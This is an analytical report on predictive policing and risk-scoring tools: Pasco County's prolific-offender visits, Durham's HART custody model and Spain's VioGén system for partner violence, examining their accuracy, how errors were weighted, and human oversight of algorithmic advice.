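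From September 2015 the office logged more than 12,500 such checks, and almost 1,000 people had been on its lists by 2020. At least one in ten of them was under 18. That is partly because the sheriff wanted to reduce burglary and car theft, and his office pointed out that teenagers commit a lot of both.

Three former members of the force told McGrory and Bedi about their orders. Chris Starnes, a lieutenant, said that at the end of every shift his superiors wanted to know how many checks his squad had done. James Steffens, a captain, said that deputies who did too few could lose special assignments or be posted far from home. Royce Rodgers, a corporal on one of the programme's dedicated teams, said that his captain told him to make the visits unpleasant enough that people would want to move. If a family refused to answer questions, his team looked for overgrown grass or faded numbers on the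 mailbox and wrote a ticket. Some people failed to pay, which could lead to a warrant and then an arrest.

Rodgers also recalled looking through a window and seeing a teenage target with a friend who was smoking. The boys would not come out, and the target's father, Robert Jones, would not make them. "We couldn't get the kids," Rodgers said. "So we arrested the dad." Prosecutors dropped the charges.

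All three men were suing the sheriff's office, which denied their claims, so their word alone is not strong evidence. But body-camera footage shows a deputy telling one mother that deputies' orders came "from the top down" and were to enforce every single violation. The lawyers who later sued on behalf of four residents obtained internal documents that also support the men's accounts. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented the residents, quotes an email in which a deputy described the aim as getting people "to move away or go to prison". A colleague listed helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses as his main achievement of the year, and his supervisor praised him for it.

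McGrory and Bedi interviewed 21 families. Three parents had no complaints, and two of them appreciated the deputies' help with children they were struggling to manage. Everyone else found the visits useless or unbearable. The help consisted of a palm-sized card with contact details for 20 organizations, and half a dozen people said they never received one.

The office defended these practices as ordinary police work and pointed out that burglaries, thefts and car thefts had fallen since 2011. They had fallen by about as much in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby. Violent crime had risen in Pasco but not in the other seven. This comparison cannot show that the visits caused the rise in violent crime, but it also doesn't support the claim that they reduced property crime.

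Under the formula, the visits could also affect the next list. Any arrest added at least a point, and deputies were under orders to arrest listed people for whatever they could. Someone they watched closely would therefore find it harder to drop out of the top 100 than someone with the same habits whom they ignored. Nobody seems to have measured how many people stayed on the list for this reason.

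### Who was following whom

In Pasco the strategy came before the tool, whereas Ferguson's warning concerned forces that build a strategy around a tool. Nocco announced in 2011 that deputies would go after likely offenders, and in 2012 he described the work to a residents' group as "bothering criminals". The scoring formula made that policy look methodical. The office told the newspaper that it had followed the recommendations of Jerry Ratcliffe, the criminologist who later ran the Philadelphia experiment, when it created the formula. Ratcliffe said that he had taught a two- or three-day course there in 2013 and had not spoken to anyone at the office for years.

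The most frequent visits do not seem to have depended on the formula either. The office said it had put Rio Wojtecki in its Top 5 because of his associates, and analysts and commanders made that decision. On this evidence, the sheriff would probably have harassed people even without a computer, and the list mainly gave him names and a way to answer objections.

Further down the ranks, though, the list did come to control what deputies did. Deputies who visited Rio acknowledged more than once that he was not getting into trouble, but said they had to keep checking because he was a target. Another teenager had finished a residential programme, passed his high-school equivalency exam and found a job at his church. A deputy told his mother that he was "still labeled in our system as a prolific offender", so the checks would continue. These deputies had the local knowledge that is supposed to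 correct a bad forecast, but they had no way to use it because their superiors were counting visits. Unlike the Los Angeles police with their patrol boxes, the people running Pasco's programme cared a great deal about the count, which may be why it influenced deputies so strongly.

Chicago is a milder case, because most commanders there did not follow the list closely enough for it to control anything. The list did change which people officers spoke to and, if the department's account is right, whom they suspected. The program drifted from protecting people to pursuing them partly because of how it was set up. Headquarters sent names to police commanders and suggested that they use the existing gang strategy, which included stiffer penalties. The commanders had officers, warrants and prosecutors available, but only one of the 22 had an arrangement with anyone who could offer something other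 than enforcement.

### The settlement

Four Pasco residents, including Robert Jones, sued the sheriff in federal court in 2021. The two sides settled for $105,000 in December 2024, shortly before trial. The sheriffs' shared insurance fund paid the settlement.

Wilson's account says that the sheriff admitted violating the Constitution in three ways. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) is a little more guarded. It concedes, in language taken from the constitutional claims, that deputies' visits went beyond the permission any member of the public has to walk up and knock on a door, that they "directly and substantially interfered" with the plaintiffs' right to family association, and that they interfered with the plaintiffs' liberty. But it also says that the sheriff denies liability. The court had already found that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, and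 had left for trial whether deputies had applied them unconstitutionally to the four plaintiffs.

The agreement's terms on future conduct are firmer. The sheriff declared that he had ended the programme and promised not to return to a substantially similar one, and the agreement depended on the court keeping the power to enforce it. He gave up the combination of naming people as prolific offenders by the 2018 method and repeatedly visiting them or their families without suspicion. The agreement does not forbid the office from scoring people for other purposes.

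### Warnings that come with help

The Pasco manual said its visits were based on focused deterrence, a strategy with a respectable record. Police and their partners identify a small group of people at high risk of serious offending and tell each person directly that further violence will bring swift punishment. They also offer help to those who want to stop, such as job training and drug treatment from social agencies. Residents often attend to say they want the violence to end and the person to succeed. The best-known example is Boston's Operation Ceasefire, which targeted gangs. Kansas City's 2013 meetings, which combined threats with offers of schooling, followed the same pattern.

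In *An Assessment of the Pasco County Sheriff's Office's Focused Deterrence Strategy*, Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn (2022) say there is robust evidence that focused deterrence can reduce serious crime. They rely mainly on a 2018 review by Anthony Braga and colleagues. An earlier review, which Saunders and colleagues cite, also found the approach promising.

This evidence offers only limited support for predictive lists. In the programmes covered by the earlier review, police and community groups chose people without a statistical model. The evaluations also did not track the individuals who were warned. Almost all of them measured crime across a whole community, and the one exception measured violence within the targeted gangs. A fall in a city's shootings cannot show whether the programme warned the right people.

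Researchers don't know which ingredient matters most. It could be the threat, the help, the voices of neighbours, or the explanation of the rules in advance. We therefore can't conclude that the Chicago and Pasco lists failed because they lacked services. The studies tested the whole package, so a police force that keeps only the list and the threat can't cite their results as evidence for its own programme. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the Pasco policies cited, told McGrory and Bedi that the Pasco programme was among the worst combinations of "junk science and bad policing" he had seen.

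Pasco later tried something closer to the original focused deterrence model. With a federal grant awarded in 2018, the sheriff's office drew up separate lists of violent and drug offenders, left out anyone under 18, and offered treatment and health services. Its letter to the people selected promised "enhanced support and increased accountability". The US Justice Department commissioned a review from Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn after the newspaper's reports about the older programme. They thought the older programme might not count as focused deterrence because it had offered no treatment.

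The reviewers found that the new programme broadly followed good practice but was limited. The county had few services to offer, staff had little time to get to know people, and residents were hardly involved. The pandemic began soon after the programme started, and six months later the Justice Department suspended the work. About three quarters of the listed people had no recorded arrest or stop while they were on a list, and arrests and stops were less common while people were listed than at other times. The reviewers thought this might be an early sign of deterrence. It could also mean that the office had listed people just after a temporary rise in arrests or stops that would have ended anyway. The reviewers counted only arrests, traffic stops and stops on foot as contact, so the figures would not include a deputy's visit to someone's home.

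## Durham and the price put on each kind of error

Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, used person-based prediction to help decide which arrested people could enter Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let those who completed it avoid a charge. Between 2016 and 2021, the force ran a model called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to support the custody officers who made these decisions. HART predicted whether, over the next two years, a suspect would commit a serious offence such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence (high risk), only lesser offences (moderate risk), or none (low risk). A moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, according to *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018). A high forecast ruled the suspect out, according to *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*,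 an account by the campaign group Fair Trials of figures it obtained from the force.

Without HART, officers weighed the evidence and the public interest. They could also consult a "gravity matrix", which scored the seriousness of the present offence but took no account of what the person might do next. Sheena Urwin, Durham's head of criminal justice, doubted that many officers looked at it in her Cambridge master's thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016). Her supervisor, the criminologist Geoffrey Barnes, had built HART with the force. Urwin and Barnes are also two of the 2018 article's four authors, so most of what we know about the tool comes from people with a stake in it.

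### 509 votes

HART is a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree uses a series of questions to assign a suspect to a risk group. One tree might check whether a suspect was under 18 at the first offence, then whether the latest arrest was within the past year, and then assign the suspect to the "moderate" group. The software worked out the questions from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012, for which the force already knew what had happened next. It built each tree from a different random selection of cases and predictors, so the trees made different mistakes. HART's forecast was the group predicted by the largest number of its 509 trees.

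The winning label doesn't show how close the vote was. In Urwin's case studies, one suspect got 454 votes for low risk, while another got 198 for low, 196 for moderate and 115 for high. The forecast was low for both, and police later arrested both for serious offences. An officer who saw only the label would have had no reason to look harder at the second suspect than at the first.

Urwin told UKAuthority that 29 of the 34 predictors concerned past offending (*HART system to assess risk of new offending*). One of the 34 was the number of intelligence reports the police held on a person, regardless of the reports' content or reliability. Suspects in the high-risk group had an average of 71 reports, compared with fewer than two in the low-risk group. Because police write these reports when they are paying attention to someone, their attention could raise that person's forecast risk even if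 every report was wrong.

### The postcode dispute

Two of the predictors described where a suspect lived. One was the first part of the postcode, which covers a district rather than a street. The other was a neighbourhood profile that Durham bought from the data company Experian. The profiles had names such as "Disconnected Youth" and "Asian Heritage". Fair Trials found that the description of "Asian Heritage" included families in cheap terraced houses whose working members generally had low-paid routine jobs.

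Urwin told Motherboard that postcodes were a "good predictor". The civil liberties group Liberty objected, in a report covered by The Justice Gap, that a postcode can stand in for other facts about a person. HART did not use ethnicity, and Urwin thought racial bias might be less of a problem in Durham, where 97 per cent of arrestees were white. Neither point addresses the concern that the model gave people worse risk ratings for living in poor areas.

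In a random forest, a postcode affects a tree's vote only in combination with other predictors. Even a small influence could matter to someone whose forecast was decided by two votes. The force could have measured the postcode's influence by rebuilding the forest without the location data and counting how many suspects changed group.

Oswald and colleagues also suggested, in a 2017 passage that Fair Trials quotes, that a feedback loop could arise if police targeted the postcodes with the riskiest suspects. But HART was used to advise custody officers, not to direct patrols, so this loop would have arisen only if the force also used the forecasts to decide which areas to target. The count of intelligence reports could have created a loop more directly. Durham began removing some of the postcode information, according to Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive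 policing*.

### What "98 per cent accurate" meant

Urwin tested HART on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, which the developers had not used to build it, and checked what each suspect did over the following two years. The forecast was right in 62.8 per cent of cases, down from an estimated 68.5 per cent when Barnes built the model. Calling everyone moderate would have been right 48 per cent of the time. Converted to 1,000 typical cases, her results were:

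| Forecast | Later arrested for a serious offence | Later arrested only for lesser offences | Not arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 63 | 100 | 22 |
| Moderate | 49 | 325 | 136 |
| Low | 7 | 58 | 240 |

The force and the university publicised a different figure. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* described the system as 98 per cent accurate at avoiding the most dangerous error, a low forecast for someone who turns out to be high risk. This is correct in the sense that only 7 of the 305 low forecasts in the table were for people who turned out to be high risk. But 88 per cent of all the suspects avoided a serious arrest, so low forecasts given at random would have been about 88 per cent accurate by the same measure.

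The accuracy figure reported for the high forecasts was flattering too. ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* put it at 88 per cent, which matches the share of high-risk suspects whom police arrested again for any offence. But a high forecast was supposed to mean an arrest for a serious offence, and only 34 per cent of those suspects had one.

Neither number is much use for judging Checkpoint, because eligibility depended on the line between moderate and high risk. Nearly one in ten of the suspects rated moderate, who were eligible, were later arrested for a serious offence. More than half of those rated high, who were not eligible, were later arrested only for lesser offences, so they were the moderate offenders the programme was meant for.

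An arrest also doesn't prove that the suspect committed an offence. Urwin described three suspects forecast as low risk who counted as dangerous errors, two of them picked at random. Police arrested one for rape and another for sexual offences against a child, but took no further action in either case. A court acquitted the third of arson and grievous bodily harm. Some or all of them may have been guilty, but the model would have treated them as serious offenders even if they were not.

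### From a cost to a cut-off

Every such tool must trade one kind of error against the other. "Not all errors are equal," Urwin told the University of Cambridge. Decision theory has a simple rule for turning that judgement into a cut-off.

Suppose that a false positive costs 1 unit and a false negative costs k units, and let p be a suspect's chance of committing a serious offence. Flagging the suspect is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Leaving the suspect unflagged is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is kp. Flagging is cheaper when

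kp > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(1 + k)

If k is 2, the rule flags anyone with a risk above one third. If k is 5, it flags anyone above one sixth.

In an invented group of 1,000 arrestees whose risk forecasts are perfectly accurate, 400 have a 2 per cent chance of committing a serious offence, 350 an 8 per cent chance, 170 a 20 per cent chance and 80 a 50 per cent chance. We would expect 110 of the 1,000 to commit one. Anyone the rule flags loses access to the rehabilitation programme.

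| | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lose access | 80 | 250 |
| Of these, would commit a serious offence | 40 | 74 |
| Of these, would not | 40 | 176 |
| Keep access but commit a serious offence | 70 | 36 |

Raising the ratio from 2 to 5 excludes the 170 people with a 20 per cent risk from the programme. Of these, 34 would become serious offenders and 136 would not, so four people are wrongly excluded for each additional offender identified. That is worthwhile if missing an offender is five times as bad as wrongly excluding someone, but not if it is only twice as bad. The arrestees and the accuracy of the forecasts are the same in both columns. Only the ratio differs, and it could easily be mistaken for a technical setting.

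The rule also assumes that flagging a dangerous person prevents the harm. In a custody suite, flagging someone means prosecuting them instead of offering them rehabilitation through Checkpoint, and prosecution may not stop them offending a year later. If Checkpoint works, keeping someone out of it could even cause an offence. A forecast of how dangerous people are does not show which of them the programme would help.

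### Durham's choice

Durham Constabulary decided how to weigh the errors, and Barnes built the weights into the model. The force most wanted to avoid telling an officer that someone was low risk shortly before that person did serious harm. A random forest has no single cut-off to adjust, so developers usually weight the errors by giving the trees extra examples of the outcome they most want to catch, which makes more trees predict it.

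Urwin reports the mix of errors the model made, but not the weight the force gave each kind. When Barnes built the model, it made 1.94 cautious errors, which put a suspect in too high a group, for every dangerous error, which put a suspect in too low a one. On the 2013 cases it made 2.26. She also calls these figures cost ratios, but neither is k. In the invented group, a k of 2 produced 40 false positives and 70 false negatives, so the error given more weight was still the more common one. Anyone who wanted to challenge Durham's choice would have needed the original weights.

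She also mistook the change from 1.94 to 2.26 for a sign that the model had become more careful in response to a more dangerous set of suspects. Nobody had rebuilt the model, so it could not have adapted to them. It made more errors of both kinds on the new cases, and most of the extra ones happened to be cautious. The share of cases in which a moderate forecast preceded a serious arrest more than doubled, from 2.3 to 4.9 per cent.

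Urwin acknowledged that deliberately overestimating people's risk would trouble some readers, and said that others would put protecting the public first. Both positions are reasonable. A force that writes down its preference is at least easier to hold to account than a custody officer who has one without knowing it. But setting that preference meant deciding how many people to prosecute to avoid one serious mistake, and the police decided this with the people who built the software. Once the decision was built into the model, an officer could depart from a particular forecast but could not change the weight the model gave to each kind of error.

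### Officers against the model

For seven weeks in autumn 2016, Durham's custody officers made their own forecasts without seeing HART's. They predicted whether police in Durham would arrest each adult suspect again within two years, and whether it would be for something serious. This gave Urwin 888 pairs of forecasts to compare.

The officers and the model gave the same label 56 per cent of the time. They would have matched about 45 per cent of the time by chance, given how often each used the three labels. They differed most over which suspects were high risk. HART put 15 per cent of suspects in that group and officers put 6 per cent, and officers agreed with only about one in ten of HART's high ratings. Officers rated nearly two thirds of suspects moderate. Urwin suspected that they were avoiding both extremes, since a wrong "low" could end with a victim and a wrong "high" could be hard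 on the suspect. If so, the officers were also weighing errors, and gave false positives more weight than the force had.

Barnes later had two years of outcomes to check. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reported his preliminary results: HART was right 53.8 per cent of the time and officers 52.2. Fair Trials compared HART's figure to flipping a coin, which isn't quite fair because a blind guess among three groups would be right a third of the time, but the figure is still poor for a model with 509 trees. HART did clearly better on low-risk forecasts, getting 78.8 per cent of them right against the officers' 66.5. A force that wanted to know whom it could safely treat leniently might find that useful. Overall accuracy is also an odd test for a model designed to sacrifice some of it. To decide whether the officers or HART did better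 by Durham's own standard, someone would have to weight each kind of error as the force had chosen to.

### Advice and eligibility

Officers were supposed to treat the forecast as advice. Oswald and colleagues say they kept their discretion and had to apply their own judgement, partly because HART used only Durham's records. A suspect with a long history in the next county could look like a first-time offender. In five of Urwin's nine case studies, the national police computer held warnings, such as those about violence or mental health, that were not in HART's data.

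But the forecast was more than advice, because it also determined who was eligible for Checkpoint. The force made about 22,000 assessments of 12,200 people, and 3,292 of those assessments forecast a high risk. If the 2013 results still held, about 1,800 of the high forecasts were for someone who was later arrested only for lesser offences. Not all of them would have got a place even without a high forecast. Fair Trials says that Durham has not released figures on how many people went to Checkpoint or to court after an assessment, so there is no way to tell how often officers overrode a high forecast, or whether they could.

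Urwin had worried about the opposite problem, that officers would follow HART when it agreed with them and ignore it when it didn't. According to BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions*, the force planned to test this by showing officers the forecasts in a random selection of cases, so that researchers could compare decisions made with and without them. The results Barnes released in 2022 were about accuracy, which doesn't show whether the forecasts changed officers' decisions. There is better evidence from Spain, where officers can change a suspect's risk score.

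### An experiment with conditions

English courts can ask whether a public body's interference with someone's rights is proportionate, meaning justified by its aim and no greater than necessary. That is hard to judge for an untested tool, because nobody yet knows how much good or harm it does. Oswald and colleagues proposed "experimental" proportionality, which would let police use an unproven algorithm for a limited time and under controls, then use the evidence from that period to judge whether it was justified. They would not allow algorithms in some decisions at all, such as those that affect the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial.

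The best argument for this is that some evidence comes only from real use. The 2013 test could not show what officers would do with a forecast. But suspects bear the risks of the experiment, and Fair Trials found it unclear whether Durham ever told them that an algorithm had played a part. A time limit also needs a date and a standard that the tool must meet by then, or the trial can go on for as long as the force likes.

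For the controls, Oswald and colleagues wrote a checklist called ALGO-CARE:

- **Advisory:** does a human officer keep the decision?
- **Lawful:** what policing purpose justifies the tool, and is the intrusion on privacy necessary?
- **Granularity:** is the forecast detailed enough for its purpose, and are the data good enough?
- **Ownership:** can the force inspect and change the code?
- **Challengeable:** who audits the tool, and do people learn that it affected them?
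- **Accuracy:** can the force justify the rates of false positives and false negatives, and recheck them?
- **Responsible:** is the use fair, open and in the public interest?
- **Explainable:** can someone explain the rules behind a result?

Under the list's granularity item, a force should also consider its justification if the tool is especially cautious about false negatives. That is the right question to ask about HART, and asking it early would make the choice of k explicit. The last item is harder to satisfy with a random forest. HART contained more than 4.2 million decision points, and Oswald and colleagues conceded that publishing them all would help few people understand the model. They suggested that forces have a data scientist who can explain it, much as a pathologist explains a post-mortem.

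The checklist has no pass mark and does not specify who should judge the answers. West Midlands Police gave that job to an ethics committee. The checklist has not become a settled national standard either. Sayer, Polajnar and Spence (2025), in *RUDI*, found that British police still lacked national guidance on developing algorithms and were working things out as they went.

### Why Durham stopped

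Durham stopped using HART in 2021 because of "the resources required to constantly refine and refresh the model" to meet ethical and legal standards, according to the statement that Fair Trials quotes. Urwin had already suggested that the force might need to rebuild the model regularly to keep up with changes in crime, since recorded violence and sexual offences in the county were rising in the years after 2013. Fair Trials pointed out that police usually justify such tools as a way to save money.

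The oversight that Oswald and colleagues had asked for therefore helped to end the experiment because of its cost, not because of any finding that HART was unfair or inaccurate. The police press reported Barnes's comparison of HART with the officers in January 2022, after the force had switched the tool off.

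## Spain and the risk scores that officers may change

When a woman in Spain tells the police that her partner or former partner has attacked her, an officer enters the facts into VioGén, a system that computes how likely the man is to attack her again. An officer who thinks the computed risk level is too low may raise it. The Interior Ministry launched the system in 2007, and police have since made nearly nine million assessments with it. They had 107,000 active cases in September 2026, up from 55,000 in 2018, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). A false negative can leave a woman without protection from a man who has already hurt her, while a false positive mostly uses up police time.

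### From the form to the patrol

Police must finish the assessment before the woman leaves the station. It takes about two hours, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The officer, never the victim, fills in the form and marks each risk indicator "yes", "no" or "not known" after checking her account against witnesses, relatives and documents. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the indicators include whether the man used a weapon, whether there were money problems and whether he had shown controlling behaviour.

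Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has helped run VioGén from its early days, told AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, that the formula gives more weight to indicators that studies have linked to repeat violence. He declined to disclose the weights. The ministry's current rules, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), state that the formula does not learn from new cases and that its cut-offs do not change as police use it. New records can change the formula only when ministry staff recalibrate it, whereas PredPol refitted its model every morning.

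The formula assigns each case one of four levels, and the level determines how soon police must reassess the case. The case numbers below are for the province of Málaga at the end of October 2026 and come from El Español's *Casi siete mujeres al día entran en el sistema VioGén en Málaga* (2026).

| Level | Active cases in Málaga | Next assessment due within |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,504 | 60 days, or 90 if no court measures apply |
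| Medium | 537 | 30 days |
| High | 28 | 7 days |
| Extreme | 1 | 72 hours |

Each level also has compulsory protective measures. At the lowest level, officers check discreetly on the woman from time to time. Women at higher levels may get patrols past their home, a place in a shelter and police monitoring of the man's movements. If the risk is extreme, police watch over the woman around the clock.

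### Ninety-five per cent

Officers kept the computed risk level in 95 per cent of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, repeated the figure in a 2022 audit and concluded that the police were leaving the decision to an algorithm. In *Spain uses an algorithm to rank how safe women are*, a report for Australian television (Diss and Wilson, 2025), the founder of Eticas still described officers as "pressing enter" 95 to 98 per cent of the time. The ministry has changed the form and the formula since 2014 and does not appear to have published a newer rate.

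Even a current figure of 95 per cent could reflect officers agreeing with the formula more than deferring to it. Nearly nine in ten of Málaga's cases are rated low, and an officer working without a computer would probably rate most of them low too. If the formula and an officer each rated 90 per cent of cases low and the rest medium, without looking at the facts or at each other's answers, they would still agree on about 82 per cent of cases.

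The rules also keep some disagreement between officers and the formula out of the record. Officers may raise a risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks the level is too high has to keep it, and the case counts as agreement. An officer may also mark a doubtful indicator "yes" before the formula runs because the woman seems to be in danger. Police can fill in the form again for up to 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the case file, so a count of changed levels would miss an officer who changed the answers instead.

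An officer who disagrees with the score and raises the level commits colleagues to more patrols and earlier reassessments. The Madrid regional government says its area has about one protection officer for every 100 women. If a unit can't provide the measures a level requires, the officer has to tell whoever controls the staff and record the problem in the system. Keeping a low level is easier, and if that decision turns out badly, the officer can point to the formula.

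### An audit from outside

Eticas began offering the ministry a free, confidential audit in 2018. The ministry welcomed the idea but did not act on it, so in 2021 Eticas started an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of partner violence. *The External Audit of the VioGen System* (2022) reports seven months of work with public data and with affected women and other people who knew the system. Eticas tried to infer how the formula behaved without seeing it.

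Of the women interviewed, 80 per cent reported problems with VioGén and only 35 per cent knew their risk level, according to a summary in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. These women may not be typical of everyone police have assessed, so the percentages are a poor guide to the whole system. elDiario.es' *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (2022) lists more useful criticisms of how the system works: rigid questions that left no room for explanation, too little weight on psychological violence, and risk levels that took account of available police resources. The last would be the most serious, because the levels would not measure danger alone. Outsiders cannot check whether resources affect the levels while the formula is secret.

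### The women whom VioGén rated low

The case of Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her after VioGén had rated her risk as low, drew the most attention. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), found that victims rarely knew about the algorithm's part in their cases. The government had released no comprehensive data on how well the system worked and had refused an outside audit of the algorithm. The AI Incident Database records 247 women killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at one of the two lowest risk levels.

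More than half the women killed had low scores, partly because most women in the system do. In Navarre in February 2025, 80 per cent of active cases were at the two lowest levels, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025). If that was typical, women at medium risk or above made up a fifth of the cases but 43 of the 98 deaths. They would have been about three times as likely to be killed as the others, despite getting more protection. This estimate is rough because it relies on one region on one day, but the levels do seem to help identify women at higher risk.

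Risk scores cannot single out the women who will die. VioGén had handled more than 831,500 women by January 2025, so the 247 deaths amount to about three in 10,000. Any formula will put some of these women at a low level unless it puts nearly everyone at a high one. Counting the low scores among the women who died therefore can't show whether the formula or the officer made a mistake. This doesn't excuse an assessment that didn't take into account something Hemid told the police.

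The same caution applies to the Madrid government's demand for an urgent review in October 2026. Four of the eight women killed by partners or former partners in the region in 2025 were in VioGén at low risk, according to Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid* (2026), and the regional minister said that the algorithms did not work. But only 132 of Madrid's 12,851 active cases were at high or extreme risk, and four deaths are far too few to test a formula. A larger gap lies outside the system, since only 22 per cent of the women killed had reported the man to the police, according to figures in RTVE's *Mejoras en el sistema Viogén y más formación en violencia de género* (2026). Officers can now open a case without the victim's complaint, and such cases make up a quarter or more of new ones.

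After nearly 20 years of data, the ministry should have a stronger defence of VioGén. According to La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026), Belén Crego, the police commissioner in charge of the system, told reporters that killings had fallen by more than 20 per cent since official statistics began. Those statistics began in 2003, four years before VioGén, and Spain passed a major law against partner violence in between, so the system could account for much of the fall or almost none of it.

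The risk levels are as hard to validate as patrol boxes, because police protection can prevent the attack that a level predicted. Researchers can still compare formulas on the same records. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime*, a 2021 study of VioGén data, reported that a machine-learning model predicted repeat violence better than the existing formula. But those records reflect the effects of past protection, and an attack that the woman never reported is counted as no attack.

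### What changed in 2025

The ministry moved police to a new platform, VioGén 2, in October 2024, and new rules took effect in the middle of 2025. The best-known change removed the lowest risk level, "unappreciated". According to the instruction, that name was inconsistent with later outcomes, since some women at that level went on to suffer serious attacks. "Low" now means the risk of an average woman among known victims, whereas "unappreciated" meant the risk of a woman in the general population.

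For many women, the change may have been mostly in wording. In Navarre, 791 of 1,956 active cases were at the "unappreciated" level a few months before it disappeared. Police used to reassess those cases within 90 days and low-risk cases within 60, according to a conference poster by Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues. The new rules set the interval at 60 days if a court has imposed measures on the man and 90 if it hasn't. A woman previously at "unappreciated" risk with a restraining order in force is therefore reassessed sooner than before, while one previously at low risk without court measures may now wait longer.

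Other changes matter more. The ministry recalibrated the formula and added indicators. When the formula flags a medium- or high-risk case as potentially lethal, officers must wait at least seven days before the first reassessment, so the level can't drop as soon as the crisis seems to have passed. Police must also tell the woman her level and the main reasons for it, and keep proof that they did. This helps her point out a threat that the form missed, which was hard before because most of the women Eticas interviewed didn't know their level.

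One passage of the instruction says that the officer takes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, but the detailed rules only let officers raise the risk score, and only because of signs that the form does not cover. They don't require officers to record those signs. This limit reflects the judgement that missing an attack is worse than protecting someone unnecessarily, much as Durham's weights did. It also prevents officers from moving a patrol from a case that the formula has overrated to a woman who needs it more.

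Nationally, medium-risk cases rose by 11.3 per cent in the first ten months of 2026, while active cases rose by 2.9 per cent. The difference could be due to the new calibration, more overrides, or more dangerous men. A team at Miguel Hernández University in Elche has been checking which indicators still predict violence and whether machine learning would help. Its director, Fernando Miró, said in El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026) that the ministry's one firm condition was that an algorithm cannot decide alone.

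The ministry now plans a larger revision. According to El Periódico's *Violencia digital o agresiones a embarazadas* (2026), López Ossorio expects the ministry to drop some indicators because they no longer predict anything. New ones would include attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy and threats to kill the children. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reported that the ministry was still developing the model in December 2026 and that the next government will have to launch it.

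### Officers and advice in experiments

Ferguson based his fear of automation bias on studies of aircraft crews. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested for this bias in 124 Dutch police officers, using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Its recommendations either matched or contradicted what an officer's professional intuition would suggest, and came with or without an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations when they matched their own view, and explanations made no difference to their trust.

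So the officers did not obey the computer blindly. Their willingness to overrule it gives some protection against bad recommendations, but less than it seems to. An officer who rejects advice because it feels wrong will reject some good advice and accept bad advice that feels right. Urwin had worried about this in Durham. In Spain, an officer who thinks that threats and humiliation are less dangerous than physical violence would see no reason to question a low risk level for a woman who had suffered only threats. If Eticas was right that the form also underrated psychological violence, such an officer would miss the same cases as the formula.

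The experiment also left out many of the pressures that might make people defer, such as a queue of complainants, a superior who dislikes overrides or a shortage of patrols. We can reasonably conclude from it that officers are able to disagree with a computer, but not that they will do so at night in a busy station.

Explanations are the usual remedy, but a later experiment gives more reason to doubt them. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, a 2025 study, gave retired police officers and members of the public predictive policing advice with explanations in text, pictures or both. None of the versions helped people match their trust to the quality of the advice, and the combined version raised the retired officers' trust without improving their decisions. That is arguably worse than no effect, because officers who trust a system more but judge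 it no better have less reason to look for its errors. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) set the goal as "appropriate" reliance, which means neither stubbornly rejecting advice nor complacently accepting it.

### Green's objection

A government that buys a doubtful tool can promise that a person will check every result. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on this promise and argued that it usually fails. He found that people struggle to tell when an algorithm is wrong and often fail to improve its results. The promise also makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor blame the person checking the results. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him on one practical reason oversight fails, which is that overseers are often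 "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

The Dutch results fit the broader version of this argument well, because officers who disagree with the machine based on their prior beliefs do little to catch errors. They don't fit the simplest version, in which people just do what the machine tells them. The point about blame also applies to Spain. When the formula is criticized, the ministry can say that professionals decide, and the professionals can say that they followed the level the ministry's formula gave them.

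Green would require the agency to justify the tool before using it, produce evidence that the proposed human check works, and submit both to public review. A ministry could fairly ask what should protect women while the agency meets this demanding standard. Removing VioGén would leave officers with their unaided estimates, which nobody has shown to be better. But the demand for evidence about the check is hard to dispute, especially in Spain. If officers had raised the level in 5 per cent of all assessments since 2007, that would be about 450,000 decisions, enough to test whether those decisions were good.

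### Testing whether an override is real

Officers need enough time to question the computed risk level. If they raise it half as often on crowded shifts as on quiet ones, with similar cases, their workload is affecting some of their decisions. They also need information that the formula lacks, such as a neighbour's account or how the man behaved at the door. They should write down their own estimate before they see the computed one, because blind estimates like those in Durham would distinguish officers who agree with the formula from those who defer to it.

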